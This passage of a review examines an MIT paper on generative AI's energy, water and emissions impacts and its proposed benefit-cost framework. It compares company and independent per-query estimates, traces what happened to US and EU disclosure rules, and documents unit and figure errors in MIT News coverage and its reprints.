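The Google figures exclude training, data storage, external networks and users' devices. The water figure covers cooling at the data center, at an average of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, but not water used at power plants or chip factories. OpenAI's figures come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method for them.

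Google's carbon figure depends on an accounting choice. Elsworth and colleagues credit the company for the clean energy it buys, which lowers the emissions counted for its electricity from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Without that credit, the figure would be about 0.09 grams per prompt instead of 0.03. Emissions that come mainly from making the hardware are about 30 percent of the total with the credit and 11 percent without it.

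Elsworth and colleagues arrived at the median of 0.24 Wh by calculating the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranking the models, and taking the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt. They did this because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a fair guide to an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total, which includes the energy-intensive ones.

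Elsworth and colleagues also report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through better models. Part of that fall could reflect prompts moving from large models to smaller ones. If most prompts move, the median drops even if no model has become more efficient. Bashir and colleagues would want to know whether the answers stayed equally good.

Independent estimates are close to the companies' figures for simple questions. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* gives a median of 0.31 Wh per query for the largest models, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie compares company figures with benchmark tests and estimates 0.1 to 0.6 Wh for text, but several to tens of watt-hours for reasoning and agent tasks.

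The French company Mistral came closer to the full assessment that Bashir and colleagues propose. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life cycle study of the company's model Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. By January 2025 the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. The study includes server manufacturing and estimates the depletion of metals and other resources.

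The average emissions per answer depend on how many answers share the total. Spread over 18 billion answers, 20,400 tonnes would come to about 1.14 grams each, the same as Mistral reports for producing one more answer. Over one billion answers, it would come to about 20 grams each. Mistral recommends that companies publish the impacts of training and of a single answer, but would make it optional to publish the share of total impacts that comes from inference. Outsiders need that share, or the number of answers, to work out the full impact of one answer.

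Mistral's emissions per answer are almost 40 times Google's. Mistral did not credit clean energy purchases, which explains a factor of about three. The rest could come from a larger model, longer answers, less efficient servers or the wider range of impacts counted, and the published figures don't let anyone separate these effects. Mistral calls its study a first approximation because nobody has yet compiled reliable data on the impacts of making GPUs.

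The IEA's estimate of less than 4 TWh a year for replacing every web search with chatbot queries covers only simple queries. If one query in a hundred were a video or agent task that used a thousand times as much energy, 4 TWh would become about 44, and those tasks would account for nine-tenths of the total. Data on the mix of tasks would therefore improve an assessment of chatbots more than a more precise figure for simple queries.

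### Benefits have no common unit

Energy use is the easy part of assessing SearchAId. A full assessment would also have to count time saved, better or worse answers, lost jobs, land use and competition for electricity. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that many system-level effects are hard to express in money, so they propose combining numbers with qualitative judgments. That seems reasonable, but it means the method can't produce a single ratio of benefits to costs for most applications. It can set out the gains and losses, but people will still disagree about how to weigh them.

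Researchers estimating the benefits of digital technology have often taken a favorable case study, such as remote work or smart electricity meters, and scaled it up to a whole economy while leaving out rebound and other negative effects. To avoid these problems, Bashir and colleagues recommend choosing case studies more randomly, stating the assumptions and extrapolating less. This would make the results more reliable, but also harder to use to judge generative AI in general.

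"The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI" states that a complete framework is beyond its scope and that a perfect one may never emerge. It sets no threshold at which an application would fail the assessment. It also leaves open whether assessments should be voluntary, stating that frameworks should "encourage (or require)" sustainable development.

### Who should do what

Bashir and colleagues ask policymakers to set clear reporting standards and make companies' data more transparent, with help from legal experts. Most of their other requests depend on this one. The Google and Mistral studies support it, since both companies tried to be thorough but produced figures that can't be compared directly. The IEA has also called for more systematic disclosure by technology companies.

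The paper recommends that company leaders help create industry standards and discuss them with governments, researchers and the public. Engineers should explain what the technology can do and keep making it more efficient. Energy companies and suppliers should plan new computing infrastructure together with improvements to the power grid.

The paper recommends that economists look for signs of a bubble like the dot-com boom and study the effects on jobs, while social scientists examine how people use and accept the technology. It also recommends that advocacy groups and think tanks do independent assessments and speak up for communities with little influence over AI companies, especially in poorer countries. These requests are sensible but general. None has a deadline, and most leave out what should happen if a company declines.

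Bashir and colleagues reject "an outright halt" to development as impractical. They give little argument for this beyond citing the open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. The institute had asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bashir and colleagues instead propose a slower, more deliberate pace. They argue that building in sustainable practices early makes a costly overhaul less likely later, which is a reason to start soon but doesn't show that a pause would fail.

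### What became of the laws

The paper cites two American measures as signs that governments were moving toward what it proposes. One is a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in March 2024, which required public companies to disclose material climate risks, as well as emissions from their own operations and the electricity they buy. The rule has never taken effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 during a court challenge and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

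The SEC then asked the appeals court to decide the case anyway. The court refused in September 2025 and told the agency to take responsibility for its own rule (Bloomberg Government, *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*, 2025). In June 2026 the SEC proposed withdrawing the entire rule, saying it exceeded the agency's legal authority (summarized in SBA Office of Advocacy, *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Managers of public pension funds objected that investors can't always get this information elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). Public comment closed on 3 August, and the SEC does not appear to have held a final vote since.

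California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 253 set a deadline of 10 August 2026 for many large companies doing business in the state to disclose certain direct and indirect emissions. Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists five other states considering similar laws. Company-wide totals would still provide only part of the data Bashir and colleagues need, because the totals don't separate AI from a company's other activities.

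The second American measure, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, was closer to the paper's proposal. It would have directed the government to investigate and measure AI's environmental impacts, and MIT suggested that the paper's framework could speed up that work. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required most developers of new general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, but it sets no limit on energy use or emissions. Regulators can request the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it, so outside researchers still depend on what companies choose to disclose.

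## How the press reported the paper

MIT presented the paper in April 2024 as a proposal for deciding whether a use of generative AI justifies its environmental impact. In January 2025, MIT's news office drew on the paper for a more general article about AI's use of electricity and water, which many other sites reprinted. That article mentions the proposal only briefly, misstates three of the paper's figures and adds several that aren't in the paper.

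### The April 2024 announcement

MIT's announcement came out two weeks after the paper and contains no figures for electricity or water. Most of it is about the benefit–cost framework. It lists the three steps of an assessment and says the researchers think one would be complex and uncertain but possible. It also suggests uses beyond the paper's two examples, including measuring carbon in soil, checking whether carbon offsets work and tracing materials for reuse.

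The announcement also includes a milder version of the paper's argument about efficiency. According to the announcement, efficiency gains have not reduced generative AI's energy use because of "voracious demand and opportunity". This is easier to defend than the paper's appeal to the Jevons paradox, because it doesn't require the efficiency gains to have caused the growth in demand.

### What changed in the January 2025 article

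In *Explained*, published by MIT News on 17 January, Zewe (2025) told general readers why generative AI needs so much electricity, water and hardware. Zewe quoted Bashir and Olivetti and named their paper but did not review it. Zewe also credited the North American figures to "scientists", although the figures came from the real estate company JLL.

| Subject | Bashir and colleagues | Zewe |
|---|---|---|
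| North America, end of 2022 to end of 2023 | Capacity under construction rose from 2,688 to 5,341 MW | Data centers' power requirements rose from 2,688 to 5,341 MW |
| World, 2022 | 460 TWh | 460 terawatts |
| World, 2026 | 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case just over 800 | Expected to approach 1,050 terawatts |
| Efficiency | Can't solve the problem alone and may make it worse | Not mentioned |
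| Benefit–cost framework | Takes up most of the paper | One sentence near the end |

The paper's wording may have caused the first mistake, since it describes capacity under construction as "measured using the datacenter power requirement". Without the words "under construction", the figures seem to cover every data center in North America, but they are far too low for that. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a 2026 Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Belle and colleagues, cites an estimate that data centers in the United States alone consumed 176 TWh in 2023, an average draw of about 20,000 MW. That is almost four times Zewe's figure for the continent. The mistake makes the industry look much smaller than it is, but it also makes its power demand appear to double in a year.

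The second mistake is to give consumption in terawatts, a unit of power. A steady 460 terawatts would add up to about 4 million TWh in a year. That is roughly 145 times the world's electricity use, based on the IEA's estimate that the 415 TWh data centers used in 2024 was about 1.5 percent of the total. Most readers who know the units will guess what Zewe meant. The mistake doesn't affect the article's ranking of data centers against countries, because the countries' figures have the same wrong unit.

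Zewe ranks data centers 11th in the world for electricity consumption in 2022, between Saudi Arabia (371 TWh) and France (463 TWh). The ranking is also wrong because the 460 TWh attributed to data centers includes cryptocurrency. Data centers alone used about 350 TWh, which would put them below Saudi Arabia.

Zewe gives only the top of the forecast range for 2026 and calls it the expected result. Data centers' fifth place in electricity consumption, "between Japan and Russia", depends on that figure. At the base case of just over 800 TWh, they would rank behind Japan. Even the IEA's summary said only that consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh.

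The omissions probably matter more than the wrong numbers. Zewe leaves out efficiency and rebound, which are the paper's main argument, though MIT's Climate Portal files the article under "Energy Efficiency". The framework appears in the second-to-last paragraph, where the researchers call for counting all the costs of generative AI and assessing the value of its benefits. Zewe doesn't mention that the method builds on life cycle assessment or that it depends on what the AI replaces. Olivetti mentions consequences at "a system level", a term from the framework, but Zewe doesn't explain it.

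The second article in the series, from September 2025, is mostly about ways to save energy. Zewe also introduces Jennifer Turliuk, a graduate of MIT's business school who helps policymakers and companies weigh the benefits and drawbacks of generative AI.

### Figures that aren't in the paper

| Figure in the January article | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and caused about 552 tons of carbon dioxide emissions | Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, in a 2021 paper |
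| A ChatGPT query uses about five times as much electricity as a web search | Unnamed "researchers" |
| A training cluster might use seven or eight times as much energy as a typical computing workload | Bashir, in a direct quotation |
| Cooling takes two liters of water per kilowatt-hour | Bashir, passing on an estimate whose source the article doesn't name |
| Data centers received 3.85 million GPUs from the three main producers in 2023, about 1.2 million more than the year before | The market research firm TechInsights |

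The GPT-3 figure has the clearest source, but the model was more than four years old when the article appeared. The water figure is too high as a general average.

The comparison with a web search quickly went out of date. Tanner and colleagues give an estimate for 2024 of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query and 0.3 Wh for a Google search, a ratio of almost ten. They add that in newer measurements a typical text query uses 0.24 to 0.3 Wh, no more than the estimate for a search. Searches may also have become more efficient, so the current ratio is uncertain, but the claim that a simple chatbot query uses five or ten times as much energy as a search is no longer reliable.

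Bashir's "seven or eight times" is hard to interpret because the quotation begins with power density, the power drawn in a given space, and ends with energy. The figure is plausible for power. The Manila Times (2026) puts an ordinary data center processor at 150 to 200 watts and a modern AI chip at 700 to 1,200 watts, so the AI chip draws 3.5 to 8 times as much power. But a chip that draws eight times the power may do far more than eight times as many calculations, so the figure can't be used to work out how much energy a given task takes.

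Bashir made two other remarks in the article that go beyond the paper. He predicted that running models would eventually take more electricity than training them. That now looks right, since Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that running models accounts for as much as 80 to 90 percent of the computing power used for AI. He also said that companies release new models every few weeks, so the energy used to train the old ones "goes to waste". This is too strong, because a model that has answered billions of questions before it is replaced has done useful work.

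### Reprints, and a correction that never came

MIT doesn't appear to have corrected the article. MIT News' *Explained* still gave data centers' consumption in terawatts in June 2025. Copies on the website of Olivetti's department in July 2026 and on MIT's Climate Portal in late November 2026 did too. The Climate Portal copy had no correction note.

Other outlets copied the article along with its mistakes. Solar Energy News carried Zewe's text within three days, and the Environmental News Network also ran it, as ENN's *Explained*. AIhub, a site about AI research, reprinted it in full in February 2025, including the incorrect unit, terawatts. The trade magazine Electricity + Control (2025) ran it that November. A Chinese translation on Wenxuecity (2025) gives the 460 figure in the correct unit, terawatt-hours, but still omits "under construction", a mistake that is harder to spot without checking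 the paper.

Some readers also mistook the MIT News article for a research result. On the day the article came out, a software company posted *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Generative AI* (2025), with a summary that begins "New MIT research shows" and includes "7-8x higher energy consumption than traditional computing". Nobody at MIT had published such a finding. The number came from Bashir's interview, in which he said a training cluster "might" consume that much, and the paper Zewe cited is a commentary based on other people's data. A website of MIT's computer science laboratory made the mistake easier by listing the article as research.

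The forecast of 1,050 TWh was repeated for the longest time. Tanner and colleagues, in April 2026, and The Manila Times, in June, wrote that data centers' electricity use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026, which would rank them fifth in the world. The Brookings briefing also uses the phrase "between Japan and Russia". It credits the figure only to "one estimate", so the MIT article is likely, but not certain, to be the source.

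By then the forecast for 2026 was plainly out of reach, since data centers had used 485 TWh in 2025 and their consumption would have had to more than double in a year. Tanner and colleagues could have seen this from their own briefing, which also gives 415 TWh for 2024 and a projection of 945 TWh for 2030. Its figures imply that data centers would use less electricity in 2030 than in 2026. The briefing went to participants in an international dialogue on AI policy, so the forecast reached people who advise governments.

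### What Bashir said in later interviews

CBS News' *Using Generative AI a lot?* is based on an interview Bashir gave to the network's Boston station and doesn't mention the paper. According to the reporter, a search with an AI model takes 10 times as much energy as the same search on the web, and generating an image takes up to 1,000 times as much. The story doesn't put these numbers in quotation marks or give a source for them.

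The figure of ten matches the ratio between the older estimates of 2.9 and 0.3 Wh. It also resembles a figure in the paper, but that one compares generating content with simpler AI tasks, not with a web search. The figure of a thousand looks too high. If a web search uses 0.3 Wh, an image would take up to 300 Wh, enough to run a 30-watt laptop for ten hours. Ritchie estimates that reasoning and agent tasks, which are among the most demanding uses of AI, take only several to tens of watt-hours.

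Bashir told the station that leaving the whole problem to users and making them feel guilty "is not the right approach", though he saw a case for "judicious use of resources". The story ends with stricter advice, to use generative AI only when absolutely necessary, but that advice does not appear in any of his quotations. His view fits the paper, which has no recommendations for individual users. It also fits his remark in the January article that users have little reason to cut back when nobody tells them how their use affects the environment.

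He gave a fuller account in the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Consequences and Benefits of Gen-AI on Climate and Where We’re Headed*, an interview published on 17 October 2025. In January he had said that most of the electricity for new data centers "must come" from fossil fuels. In the interview he explained that companies want to build in two or three years, which is too fast for new renewable power to keep up, so they turn to gas. Over a longer period, he argued, they could match new data centers with clean power.

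Tanner and colleagues report waiting times that support him. A data center takes two to three years to design and build, while a large new grid connection in the established European and North American hubs takes seven to ten years on average. But they also cite a Duke University study which found that the US grid could take on roughly 100 gigawatts of extra data center demand without new power plants if the data centers cut their use during the few hours of highest demand each year. That would ease the capacity shortage but wouldn't make the electricity clean, because existing gas and coal plants could run for more hours.

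Asked how generative AI could help with climate change, Bashir named weather forecasting and power grid management, but added that many of these applications use traditional AI. Bashir called the benefits of generative AI "more hypothetical, and we need to wait and see". The examples in the Brookings briefing mostly support this. Google DeepMind's system, which raised the value of wind energy by about 20 percent, forecasts wind power 36 hours ahead rather than generating content. Microsoft's tools for designing materials and speeding up the licensing of carbon-free electricity are probably closer to generative AI, but the briefing gives no measured savings for them.

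The framework asks assessors to draw the same distinction, although Bashir didn't mention it in the interview. He called companies' recent environmental reports "a step in the right direction", and asked what incentive a company has to move its computing from Poland or Tennessee to Quebec, where electricity is cleaner. He also raised harms that the paper barely discusses, including noise from data centers, higher electricity bills for people living nearby and the small number of jobs the centers create.

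### Attention to the framework itself

Large news organizations have been more interested in Bashir than in the paper. According to MIT News, he told the Associated Press that fossil fuels power most new data centers, and he spoke to Smithsonian Magazine about the damage done by mining rare earth elements for GPUs. MIT News also summarized a Wired story in which he said that companies answer users as fast as they can to keep them from leaving, which has a large effect on energy use. All three summaries describe him as an expert and don't mention the paper.

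Researchers cite the paper, but it is hard to find anyone who has applied its framework or criticized it in detail. The Social Science Research Council lists the paper in an online library, with the abstract and no commentary. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026), a proposal for the design of generative systems, lists the paper in its references and shares Bashir's concern about guilt. It warns that showing people the environmental impact of their requests without giving them a way to act on it could make them feel guilty rather than better informed.
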